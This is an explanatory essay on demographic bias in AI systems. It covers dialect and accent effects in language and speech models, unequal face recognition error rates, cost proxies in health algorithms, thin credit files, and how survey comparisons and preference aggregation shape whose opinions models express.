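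Those models are now old, but newer studies still find the problem. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate the writers of tweets in the two dialects, sometimes one at a time and sometimes in pairs. The bias was stronger when a model saw both versions together. This matters for employers and landlords, who often choose between applicants. Asking a model to score each applicant's letter separately would avoid the extra bias from comparison, but not the bias already present in separate scores.

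Comparing these two dialects cannot show whether a model reacts to race or to low prestige, because African American English is associated with both. According to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji tried to separate the two by adding Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Both suggest a Nigerian writer, but the standard variety has more prestige. If a model rates only Pidgin lower, prestige is the more likely explanation, whereas if it rates both lower, the writer's apparent race or nationality may matter more.

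Abdullah and Orji wrote 260 sets of sentences, each expressing the same meaning in all four varieties. They asked ten open models to assess the writer as a tenant, a neighbor and a roommate, to see whether bias changed as the relationship became closer. They collected more than half a million scores measuring how strongly the models relied on words such as "reliable" and "trustworthy" or "shady" and "corrupt". The models associated different varieties with different stereotypes.

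Orji argues that any difference must come from the dialect, since the meaning is the same. The wording would be the cause, but a model could react to it for different reasons. It might associate Pidgin with Nigerians, with poverty or simply with informal writing, which could seem out of place in a rental application. The applicant loses the apartment in each case, which is an allocative harm, but a developer would need to know the reason to correct it. Removing names and photographs from the application would not help.

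Two stages of training may contribute. Haq and Saldías cite research showing that the filters developers use to clean training data disproportionately remove African American English, which makes up only 0.007 to 0.18 percent of documents in major datasets. They also cite a study of reward models, which learn from human ratings and then score a chatbot's answers during training. The reward models were on average 4 percent less accurate on African American English texts and often scored the more standard version higher. A developer could therefore add more of the dialect to the training data and still have a reward model that penalizes it.

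### When a system mishears a speaker

Speech adds a further source of error, because the system first has to work out what the person said. Researchers usually measure this with the word error rate:

$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the number of words the system replaced with wrong ones, $D$ the number it left out, $I$ the number it added and $N$ the number of words in the correct transcript.

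Suppose someone who stutters wants to say "I want to book a taxi" and repeats the first word twice. One system writes "I I I want to cook a taxi", which adds two words and gets one wrong. The intended sentence has six words, so the error rate is 50 percent. Another system treats a long pause as the end of the request and stops after "I want to". It leaves out three words, so its error rate is also 50 percent. The first transcript is still mostly usable, but the second doesn't include what the person wanted. Developers who want to serve people who stutter therefore need to test whether those users can complete a task, as well as count wrong words.

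More data from the affected speakers can reduce such errors substantially. *AfriVox* (2026) tested speech models on African languages and accents and found large differences in performance, even among languages that the developers listed as supported. Unscripted speech, which is how most people talk to a phone, also caused problems. In the same study, further training an existing model, Qwen2.5-Omni, on three Nigerian languages cut its word error rate by up to 54 percent, a reduction that would bring a rate of 40 percent down to about 18.

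Transcription errors can also lower other people's opinion of the speaker. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) replaced the original voices in videos of TED talks with AI-generated ones, using different accents for the same talk. Viewers rated the speaker and the content lower when the subtitles contained errors. A lecturer whose accent produces more errors may therefore seem less competent to an audience that would have understood her without subtitles. Better recognition would remove this disadvantage, because the system's errors cause it.

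### When it hears correctly and answers worse

A system can understand a speaker's words and still respond differently because of their voice, a problem that better speech recognition does not solve. This concern has grown as developers build models that take in sound directly. Older voice assistants usually converted speech to text first, so the component that produced the answer never received the accent.

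*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) tested three such models with speech in six accents. Answers given to speakers with an Eastern European accent won only 31.6 percent of direct comparisons for helpfulness and lost to those for every other accent. Two of the models transcribed all the accents about equally well, so mishearing is unlikely to explain the whole difference. However, a model might transcribe a sentence correctly when asked to, yet lose some of its meaning when answering.

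Helpfulness scores for the best- and worst-served accents differed by 0.59 points in LFM2-Audio and by 0.14 in Qwen3-Omni, which gave the best answers overall. In 88 percent of comparisons for respectfulness, the answers tied. A user who received a polite but less helpful answer would have little reason to suspect a problem, since they could not see what other people received.

Models' advice may vary more with a speaker's accent than their reviews of job candidates do. *VIBE* (2026) used recordings of real people to measure how much models' answers changed with accent. In a collection with 24 speakers, the average score was 8.25 for advice and 1.97 for candidate reviews. Advice also scored highest and candidate reviews lowest in a separate collection of recordings, and the models ranked similarly in both (correlation 0.76). The scores measure how much answers changed, not whether they became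 worse. Even a small average change in candidate reviews could decide between two closely matched applicants.

A developer can find out which problem a speaker faces by comparing the model's answers to a recording, to its own transcript of the recording and to a transcript that a person has corrected. If only the corrected transcript gets a good answer, the model has transcribed the speech wrongly, and more recordings from similar speakers should help. If both transcripts get good answers but the recording does not, the voice itself is changing the response. The developer could then pass only the text to the part of the system that answers. This would hide the accent, but it would also remove useful information such as tone, and it would not help a speaker whose grammar the model penalizes.

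## People whom sensors and stand-in measures misread

A speech system that writes "cook a taxi" when someone asks to book one has included the speaker but recorded her words incorrectly. Similar errors affect people whose faces, illnesses or debts a system has on file.

A record can mislead in several ways. Software can mistake one person's face for another's. A hospital can know exactly what a patient's care cost last year and wrongly treat that as a measure of how sick she is. A lender's facts about an applicant can all be accurate but too few to judge him by.

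### One threshold, unequal errors

Face recognition software turns each photograph into a list of numbers and compares two lists to get a similarity score, $s$. If the score reaches a threshold, $T$, the system treats the photographs as showing the same person. A false match occurs when it accepts photographs of two different people, and a false non-match when it rejects two photographs of the same person:

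$$\text{FMR}=P(s\ge T\mid\text{different people}),\qquad \text{FNMR}=P(s<T\mid\text{same person})$$

Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate (FMR) and raises the false non-match rate (FNMR).

Suppose face recognition software gives pairs of different people similarity scores that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average score is 1.0 in one group and 1.5 in another, whose faces the software is worse at telling apart. If the software declares a match above a threshold of 3.0, it falsely matches about 1 pair in 32,000 in the first group and 1 in 740 in the second. The half-point difference in averages makes false matches about 43 times as common in the second group, because the threshold is far out in the tail of both curves.

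Raising the threshold to 3.5 would lower the second group's false match rate to what the first group's was before. But it would also raise false non-matches from 0.4 to 2.3 percent for everyone, if scores for the same person average 5.0 with a standard deviation of 0.75. The operator usually can't set a separate threshold for each group, because the system has no advance information about who is in the photograph.

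### From *Gender Shades* to current tests

In the best-known early study, *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They collected portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and classified each person's skin tone. IBM's program got the gender wrong for about 12 percent of people overall, but for 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women and 0.3 percent of lighter-skinned men.

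These programs analyzed one face at a time, so the study doesn't show how often face recognition confuses one person with another. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests that, using algorithms that developers submit. It reported in 2019 that false positive rates often varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates often varied by factors below 3. False positives were most common for West African, East African and East Asian people.

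NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) reports that the leading face recognition algorithms are very accurate but generally still make more errors for some groups than for others. False positives are more common for African and Asian faces, for women, and for the old and the very young, though there are exceptions. The table gives figures for one algorithm at a single threshold, set for a nominal false match rate of about 1 in 33,000.

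| Group | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | 1 in 16,000 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | 1 in 200 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | 1 in 72 |

The rate for the older Nigerian women is more than 200 times the rate for the young Polish men. Each figure comes from comparing people of the same sex, age group and country, who probably look more alike than random pairs do. That may be why even the Polish men's rate is worse than the nominal rate.

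NIST used high-quality portraits, so bad photographs do not explain these false matches. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes such differences to algorithms that give higher similarity scores to some groups, which can happen when the training data include too few faces from those groups. False non-matches depend much more on the picture. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a camera that nobody adjusts for a very tall or short person captures the face at an angle. A better camera can therefore reduce false non-matches without preventing false matches.

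Aging also causes false non-matches. In *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) reports that one algorithm missed 15.5 percent of women and 22.3 percent of men when searching for people first photographed as young teenagers and again ten years later. Algorithms work best on people aged 30 to 60, and some handle aging much better than others.

### Searching a large database

A false match rate of 1 in 10,000 sounds harmless until a system compares one face with a whole database. If the system makes every comparison separately, the chance that a search for a person from group $i$ produces a false alarm is roughly

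$$\text{FPIR}_i\approx\sum_j n_j\,\text{FMR}_{ij}$$

where FPIR stands for "false positive identification rate", $n_j$ is the number of people from group $j$ in the database and $\text{FMR}_{ij}$ is the rate at which the software confuses the two groups.

In NIST's worked example, a database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The software falsely matches 1 pair of women in 100,000 and 1 pair of men in 10 million, and never confuses a woman with a man. A search for a woman who isn't in the database has about a 20 percent chance of a false alarm, compared with 0.8 percent for a man. After 1,000 such searches for each sex, the operator can expect about 200 false alarms for women and eight for men, although women make up a fifth of the database.

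Training the software on more faces from a group may help it tell members of that group apart, but adding more of their faces to the database gives it more chances to mistake someone else for a person in it. A watchlist that contains many people from one group therefore increases the risk of a false match for members of that group who are not on it.

Differences in false alarm rates between groups depend heavily on the algorithm. With one algorithm that NIST tested, false alarms were about 200 times as common for East Asian women as for East European women. The test database contained 3.4 times as many East Asian women, so the software itself accounts for a factor of roughly 60. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women.

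British police use software with similar disparities. In December 2025, the Guardian reported that the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, had tested the tool that searches photographs in the Police National Database. At a low threshold, the false positive rate was 0.04 percent for white people, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people. Among Black people, it was 0.4 percent for men and 9.9 percent for women. Police leaders had raised the threshold to reduce the bias, which cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56 to 14 percent. They reversed the decision after forces complained of losing leads.

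NIST recommends setting the threshold to limit false positives for the worst-affected group. As the British case shows, this makes operators miss more matches, and it mostly benefits people they never meet. Some investigators use no threshold and ask for a fixed number of candidates. If the person they want isn't in the database, every candidate is the wrong person, and a human reviewer has to rule them all out. Grother points out that people find it hard to compare unfamiliar faces, especially when they are tired or looking at a demographic group that is new to them.

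### What identity providers check

Companies also use face recognition to confirm identity online, usually by comparing a selfie with the photograph on a document. A false match can help an impostor, and a false non-match shuts out the genuine person. Patrick Grother, who works on these tests, said in NIST's 2019 news release that trying again can usually fix a failure to unlock a phone. A second attempt does not help someone whose face fails every time, like the forum poster whom Yoti's age check never recognized. Such a person needs another way to prove who they are, and a later section describes people who lost benefits because they had none.

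The UK's Office for Digital Identities and Attributes (OfDIA) requires the services it certifies to complete an annual survey on inclusion. OfDIA's *Inclusion monitoring report findings 2024* reported that 49 percent of services using biometrics, such as face or fingerprint recognition, offered an alternative to people who didn't want to use them. Around 30 percent had accuracy figures for different demographic groups. In OfDIA's *Inclusion monitoring report findings 2025*, the shares had risen to 52 and 41 percent. In both years, most services lacked the figures they would need to tell whether their checks failed some groups more often.

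Providers also tested for bias in different ways, which made their results hard to compare. OfDIA's *Using data to improve inclusion in certified digital identity services* (2025) describes how the office used the first survey to revise its certification rules. The new version added more specific testing requirements, according to Biometric Update's *UK digital ID inclusivity can benefit from biometric bias testing consistency*. In October, McConvey (2026) reported in *UK digital ID providers improve accessibility, but biometric alternatives lag* that OfDIA's latest review found better accessibility but continuing shortfalls in demographic testing and in alternatives to biometrics.

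Of the two, an alternative route helps more people directly because it works for anyone the camera fails, including people with facial injuries and others too few to show up in a demographic test.

### When spending stands in for illness

An accurate measurement can still misread people if it measures the wrong thing. The standard example comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). American hospitals and insurers wanted to enroll the patients with the greatest medical needs in programs that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. They chose patients using software that predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, based on insurance records but not race.

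Obermeyer's team obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. Their argument has three steps:

1. They compared patients with equal scores. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the program, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.
2. They checked whether the software predicted costs badly for Black patients. It didn't. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs.
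3. They compared patients who were equally ill. Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less, because they faced more barriers to getting care and received less of it.

The software predicted costs correctly, but costs understated Black patients' needs. Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending for a white patient and $1,600 for a Black patient, and a program admits anyone with predicted costs of at least $8,000. Even with flawless predictions, the program would admit white patients with four conditions but Black patients only with five. Better cost data or a larger model could not remove this gap.

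Changing what the model predicted reduced the disparity between Black and white patients. The researchers trained new models on the same data, one to predict total costs and another to predict the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group under the cost model and 26.7 percent under the chronic-conditions model. The researchers then worked with the software's manufacturer on a score that combined predicted health with predicted costs. Black patients had been sicker than white patients with the same score, and the combined score reduced this gap by 84 percent.

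The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. A doctor has to diagnose a condition before it appears in the records, so people who rarely see a doctor look healthier than they are. If Black patients had more undiagnosed illness, the true gap was larger than the team measured.

Newer clinical models can also tie care to money. Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases and varied only the patient's social and demographic labels. The models recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI significantly more often when patients were labeled as high-income. They may have learned this pattern from texts about the care people receive, which depends partly on what they can afford. The experiment can't confirm this, and a stereotype about rich patients would produce the same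 result. But it does show that a system can favor wealthier patients even if nobody chose cost as its target.

### How a thin file can cost someone a loan

Lenders in the United States rely on credit scores, which summarize a person's record of borrowing and repaying. Someone with only one recently opened credit card has a "thin file". Lerman's restaurant worker in Camden, who was paid in cash, would have a thin file at best. A lender learns little about an applicant from a thin file, even if everything in it is true and relevant.

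When evidence is weak, the most accurate estimate of a person lies close to the average. If $x$ is what an applicant's own record suggests and $\mu$ is the average for similar applicants, the best estimate is

$$\hat q=\mu+\rho\,(x-\mu),\qquad \rho=\frac{V_{\text{true}}}{V_{\text{true}}+V_{\text{noise}}}$$

where $V_{\text{true}}$ is how much applicants really differ from one another and $V_{\text{noise}}$ is how much their records vary by chance. The weight $\rho$ is close to 1 for a long, informative file and close to 0 for a very thin one.

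Suppose two groups are equally reliable, each with bell-curve scores averaging 50 and a standard deviation of 10. One group has long files ($\rho=0.8$) and the other has thin files ($\rho=0.2$). The lender approves anyone whose estimated reliability is at least 60.

| | Long files | Thin files |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate for the group | 50 | 50 |
| Estimate for a person whose record suggests 70 | 66 | 54 |
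| Share of the group approved | 13% | 1% |
| Share whose true reliability is at least 60 | 16% | 16% |

The lender applies the same rule to everyone, and its estimates are correct on average for both groups, but it approves 13 percent of one group and 1 percent of the other. A thin-file applicant would need a record suggesting 100 to get the loan. A test for average bias alone would not detect the difference in approval rates.

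Noise can also increase approvals. If the lender lowered its requirement to 40, it would approve 87 percent of the group with long files and 99 percent of the group with thin ones, although only 84 percent of each group would meet the standard. Thin files hurt good borrowers most when the lender wants applicants who are better than average, but when it accepts almost anyone, thin files mainly make bad risks harder to identify.

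In *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found that widely used credit scores predicted default less precisely for minority and low-income applicants in the American mortgage market. Most of the extra noise came from the credit reports, including thin files (those with little credit history), and little came from how the scoring formula used them. Using a model of the market, they estimated that making the scores equally precise across groups would remove about half of the disparity in approval rates.

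A refusal also keeps the file thin, since the applicant gets no chance to build a repayment record. This resembles the loop in which badly served users leave and the system loses their data, except that here the lender turns people away. Records of rent, utility bills or bank balances could break the loop, but they would also expose more of the applicant's life to the lender, and a missed electricity bill could count against someone who previously had no record.

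Some medical records are also less informative for one group than for others. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality*, studied predictions of colorectal cancer in 77,836 American adults. A reported family history of the disease predicted cancer less well for Black participants, whose family histories are less reliably documented. A model that ignored race underestimated their risk. Adding race improved the predictions for them and placed more of them in the high-risk group, which could help them get screened. This was only a partial repair, because it did not improve the records themselves.

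### Finding the cause and choosing the repair

A developer who finds that a system fails one group can look for the cause by checking a sample of people from each group more carefully:

1. *Measure the same thing again with a trusted method.* If the original records are wrong more often for one group, the sensor or its software is at fault. Face recognition may need better lighting to reduce false non-matches and a better algorithm to reduce false matches.
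2. *If the records are right, compare people with equal scores on the outcome that matters.* A difference in the average, such as 4.8 chronic conditions against 3.8, points to a bad proxy. The developer should choose a different target.
3. *If the averages agree, check how well the score separates people within each group.* A lower AUC for one group suggests that the system knows too little about its members, and the developer should look for more information about each person. The AUC can also be low because the group's members really do differ less in risk.

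Choosing the wrong fix can waste years of work. More complete billing data would not have corrected the hospital software's scores, and a lender that changed the outcome its model predicts would still know little about an applicant with one card.

More than one cause can be present. The checks also depend on a trustworthy measure of the truth. Hospitals can count diagnoses and NIST knows who is in its photographs, but a lender doesn't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could estimate this by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and seeing how many repay.

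## Whose values and opinions a model expresses

No record shows whether a government ought to reduce differences in income, whereas a lender can eventually find out whether a borrower repaid. When people disagree about such a question and a chatbot gives one answer, that answer matches some people's opinions and not others'. Researchers find out whose opinions it matches by asking models questions from opinion surveys and comparing the answers with people's.

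### Scoring a model against a survey

Two 2023 studies established the method of comparing models' answers with survey responses. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built a test called OpinionQA from Pew Research Center surveys and used it to compare models' answers with those of demographic groups in the United States. Americans aged 65 and over were among the groups the models reflected least well. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus and colleagues introduced GlobalOpinionQA, which uses international surveys to compare models' answers with those of people in different countries.

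The simplest score compares one person with one model on one question:

$$A=1-\frac{|a_p-a_m|}{R}$$

Here $a_p$ and $a_m$ are the numbers of the options that the person and the model chose, and $R$ is the number of options available. If the person picks 5 on a five-point scale and the model picks 2, the score is 1 − 3/5, or 0.4. Researchers average this score over all the questions and then over all the people in a group.

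Scores of this kind look higher than they should. Because the formula divides by the number of options, two people at opposite ends of a five-point scale still score 0.2. A model that always picks the middle option on that scale never scores below 0.6, since no answer is more than two steps away. A high average can therefore mean that a model's answers match people's views or that it avoids taking a position.

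### Which Europeans the models agree with

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, used this score to compare ten commercial models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey in 2023 and 2024, which covered 29 European countries and Israel. They chose 47 questions on subjects such as trust, climate change, income inequality and gay rights. They asked every model each question 20 times in English, took the most common answer, and left out eight questions that some models did not answer.

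Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score, 0.745, followed by Mistral Large at 0.708 and two older Claude models at about 0.70. The DeepSeek models scored about 0.61. GPT-5.5 scored 0.581, level with the lowest of the ten models. This ranking is weak evidence of whose values the models express, because the top two models were also the two that tended to choose the middle of the scale.

Differences between groups are more informative because every group was compared with the same answers. The table shows the average gap between some groups across the models.

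| Closer to the models | Further from the models | Gap in score |
|---|---|---|
| Swedes | Bulgarians | 0.090 |
| Protestants | Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians | 0.051 |
| People most comfortable on their income | People struggling most on theirs | 0.039 |
| Women | Men | 0.010 |

On a five-point question, each step of disagreement lowers the score by 0.2. If all the questions had five options, the income gap would equal one extra step of disagreement on about every fifth question, and the gap between Swedes and Bulgarians would equal almost one extra step on every second question.

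The models' answers were also closer to those of people with more education, especially doctorates, and of people in white-collar jobs. They tended to be further from those of unemployed people, more religious people and people with no interest in politics. Muslims had the lowest average similarity of any demographic group. On questions about gay rights and gender equality, most of the models either supported equal rights or declined to answer. Wightman and colleagues think traditional views on these subjects may explain the religious gap and perhaps the difference between men and women. They also checked whether some groups choose extreme options more often, and found that this did not account for the main results.

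Country explained 15 to 22 percent of the variation in individual scores for most models, about as much as 15 personal characteristics combined, or more. The extremes were 7 percent for Mistral Large and 28 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Reweighting the data to give every country the same demographic mix barely changed the gaps between countries, so differences in who lives in each country don't explain them. For most models, country mattered much less on the 21 questions about personal values, such as how much the respondent resembles a briefly described person. National politics and media may therefore account for much of country's influence on the other questions.

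Country and personal characteristics together explained 28 to 43 percent of the variation, leaving more than half unexplained. A model whose answers are close to the average Swede's can still be far from a particular Swede's, even if a developer knows her age, income, religion and education.

The survey may also make a model's opinions look more consistent than they are. DeepSeek V4 gave the same answer all 20 times on only 15 percent of the questions, and the main analysis counted only its most common answer to each. The team did not vary the wording of the questions, and a model's choice on a multiple-choice question may not match what it writes when someone asks for advice.

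### Describing a group and answering like it

The result also depends on how researchers read a model's answer. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared two ways to get a model to represent a group's opinions. The first has the model answer as a typical member of the group and reads the probabilities it gives to the option letters, which determine the answer a user would see. The second asks the model to state what percentage of the group would choose each option.

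The two methods often give different results. On questions from the World Values Survey, the most likely answer differed between them in 37 percent of cases, averaged over three open models. For example, a model might write that 40 percent of a country would choose A and 35 percent would choose B, but choose B when it answers the question itself.

The written percentages matched the surveys better than the answer probabilities did, scoring 0.84 to 0.88 against 0.77 to 0.80, mostly because their spread was closer to that of the human answers. On a scale from 0 (everyone gives the same answer) to 1 (every option is equally popular), the human answers averaged 0.77, the written percentages 0.83 to 0.87, and the answer probabilities only 0.17 to 0.51. A model can therefore describe a divided country fairly well and still give almost every user the same answer.

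People in the same country often disagree. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) reports that in 56.8 percent of the question-country pairs in GlobalOpinionQA, no answer had more than 60 percent support.

A model can also match a population's answers by coincidence. Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely their answers matched the percentages OLMo-3.1-32B wrote. Mongolia came second, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly across the options, so any model that guessed nearly equal percentages would have matched them well.

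Liu and colleagues proposed blending the two distributions. Across six models and three sets of questions, the blend's top answer matched the model's own answer 95.6 percent of the time, up from 71.6 percent for the written percentages. The share of answers that would have to change to match the human distribution rose from 28.8 to 33.8 percent with the blend. Blending gives researchers a more accurate estimate of what a model will do, but it does not change what users get.

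### How pooled feedback outvotes people

Training on human feedback can turn a small majority among raters into a large one in a model's answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) uses the mathematics of voting to analyze the three steps of the standard method.

Raters first compare pairs of answers. Suppose 55 percent prefer answer A and 45 percent prefer answer B.

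The developer then trains a reward model, which gives each answer a score $r$. It usually assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A depends on the difference between the scores:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

To reproduce the 55 percent, the difference must be $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.20.

Finally, the developer trains the chatbot to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior. In the ideal case, the trained model's probability of giving answer $y$ is

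$$\pi(y)\propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability before this training and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, or regularization. If the model started out giving A and B equally often and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the odds in favor of A become $e^{0.20/0.1}$, or about 7.4 to 1. The chatbot gives the majority's answer about 88 percent of the time.

The reward model recorded the split correctly, but the last step exaggerated it. With $\lambda=1$, the chatbot would have kept the 55–45 split. With no penalty, it would always give A, however small the majority.

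This exaggeration is useful when the question has a right answer. If 55 percent of raters pick the correct solution to an equation and the rest make a mistake, everyone is better off with a chatbot that is right 88 percent of the time. The standard method treats disagreement as this kind of error. But if the raters are split 55 to 45 over values, the method leaves the 45 percent with a chatbot that seldom gives the answer they prefer.

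### When a third answer changes the winner

The majority can lose too. Suppose raters also see an answer C. The 55 percent rank the answers A, B, C, and the other 45 percent rank them B, C, A. If every pair comes up equally often, the answers win these shares of their comparisons:

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 0.725 |
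| C | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.225 |

B now has the highest average, although most people prefer A to B. The Borda rule ranks options this way, by their average success against the others. Halpern and colleagues give a proof that a reward model that can assign any score to each answer ranks answers in the same order as the Borda rule. In the example, B's fitted reward is about 0.53 higher than A's, so with $\lambda=0.1$, a chatbot that started out equally likely to give each answer would give B more than 99 percent of the time.

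That may be a reasonable compromise, since B is everyone's first or second choice, while A is the last choice of 45 percent. The Borda rule favors broadly acceptable answers, and critics object that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

The reason B won is harder to defend. Everyone prefers B to C, so C could be just a clumsier wording of B, yet adding it to the comparisons reversed the result. Chatbots readily produce many versions of the same answer, so the number of paraphrases in the training data can affect which view wins. Procaccia and colleagues, whose work the survey covers, proposed giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others, but the developer then has to decide what counts as a close resemblance.

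The way a developer records the votes can change the outcome, even with the same raters and opinions. Many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair and discard the percentages. Under that practice, A would win because it beats both B and C by majority vote.

None of these records show how much people care. The 55 percent may only slightly prefer A, while the 45 percent may find it insulting. According to Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per rater is not enough to distinguish an indifferent population from one split between strong opposing preferences. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons per rater are enough to tell them apart.

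### When raters disagree

Whether a developer should preserve a 55 to 45 split depends on whether it reflects differing values or mistakes. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined this question using HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 online posts that three people each labeled as hate speech, offensive or normal. The labelers disagreed on 48.7 percent of the training posts. For 42.6 percent of the disputed posts in the test set, they disagreed only about whether the post was hate speech or offensive.

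Carelessness does not seem to explain most of these disagreements. The labelers also highlighted the words behind their decisions, and in 58 percent of the pairs who chose different labels, more than half of the words marked by either person were marked by both. They apparently saw the same evidence but applied different thresholds. The study had only three labelers per post and no information about their backgrounds, so it cannot show whether those thresholds reflect cultural differences.

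Muhumuza and colleagues trained three classifiers. One learned only the majority label, another learned the share of votes each label received, and the third learned each labeler's judgments separately and averaged them.

| Classifier | Accuracy when labelers agreed | Accuracy when they disagreed | Confidence when wrong on hateful-or-offensive posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71% |
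| Proportions | 80.2% | 57.7% | 65% |
| Separate labelers | 82.6% | 54.5% | 50% |

The researchers conclude that changing the training method does not solve the problem. But the "correct" answer for a disputed post is decided by majority vote, so a classifier that agrees with the minority is marked wrong. The fall in confidence is more useful, because a moderation system could send low-confidence posts to a person instead of deleting them automatically.

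People may also find several answers to the same question acceptable. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, give the example of Malaysia's date of independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which included Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963. The researchers asked 20 Malaysians to judge three answers to each of 107 questions, with three people judging each question. For 79 percent of the questions, at least two answers were each accepted by at least two of the three judges, so choosing a single answer would discard another that a majority accepted.

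That figure is weaker evidence than it appears. The judges accepted 65 percent of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 percent of the questions would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. The study shows that people often accept more than one answer when they don't have to choose one, but the percentage does not show that the rejected answers belong to distinct cultural viewpoints.

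Comparisons between answers also don't record people's reasons. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analyzed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49 percent, but people meant different things by it. Some wanted expert consensus, some wanted all sides of an argument, and some wanted unpopular views that they thought others were suppressing. Two raters could therefore pick opposite answers, each because it seemed more truthful.

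Other wishes conflicted. Of the people who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57 percent wanted it to and 33 percent did not. Many attached conditions, such as avoiding a behavior unless the user asks for it. People cannot express such a condition in a single choice between two answers, though a chatbot could easily follow it.

### Other ways to combine views

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to a single fitted reward. Max-min training, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, raises the satisfaction of the least satisfied group as far as possible:

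$$\max_\pi\ \min_g\ E_{y\sim\pi}[r_g(y)]$$

where $r_g$ is the reward according to group $g$. It protects small groups, but it takes no account of their size. If two groups want opposite answers with equal intensity, each gets its way half the time, even if one has 95 percent of the people. The developer also has to know the groups and be able to compare their satisfaction.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a proportional method that needs no group labels. For each answer, the method finds the lowest share of people who prefer it in any comparison with another answer. That share is an upper limit on how many people can have the answer as their first choice. The method then gives each answer a probability proportional to its limit. In the example, the limits are 0.55 for A, 0.45 for B and 0 for C, so the chatbot gives A 55 percent of the time and B 45 percent.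 With more answers, people's first choices often can't be determined exactly from comparisons, so the probabilities match them less closely.

The proportional method ignores second choices and doesn't guarantee that an answer will win if a majority prefers it to every other. Kim and colleagues proved that no method can offer both that guarantee and proportionality. In a test using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the proportional method's recommendations beat a randomly chosen film 60 percent of the time, versus 78 percent for the standard method. Developers can adjust a setting to move between the two methods.

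Pairwise calibration uses several reward models instead of one. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) choose and weight the models so that, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the models that prefer an answer equals the share of people who prefer it. For example, if 55% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A, one reward model would use the first ranking with a weight of 0.55, and another would use the second with a weight of 0.45. The developer trains a chatbot on each reward model and can pick a chatbot at random or let the user choose.

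Finding a perfect set of reward models is computationally intractable in general, but a small set can come close. On four datasets, two to four models often matched the raters' votes better than any single model that must pick one side of every comparison. Such a model is easy to beat, because it is off by 45 percentage points whenever raters split 55 to 45. The developer has to train and run several chatbots. The reward models also need not correspond to real groups, because different populations can produce the same votes. A developer can remove extreme reward models with little loss of accuracy, which protects users from views that most people reject but leaves the people who hold those views unrepresented.

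The table applies these rules to the three-answer example. It assumes that users have the same opinions as the raters and, for max-min, that a first choice is worth two points, a second choice one and a last choice none.

| Rule | Chatbot gives A | Chatbot gives B | Users who get their first choice | Users who get their last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted reward, $\lambda=0.1$ | under 1% | over 99% | 45% | under 1% |
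| Majority label for each pair | 100% | 0% | 55% | 45% |
| Max-min | 33% | 67% | 48% | 15% |
| Proportional, or calibrated with random choice | 55% | 45% | 50.5% | 25% |

Choosing answers at random to match the population's split gives fewer users their first choice than always giving A, because many people get an answer meant for somebody else. But with random choice, the same 45 percent do not lose every time. The standard method does surprisingly well here because B is an acceptable compromise. If A and B were the only options, there would be no compromise, and the standard method would leave most of the minority with the answer they like least.

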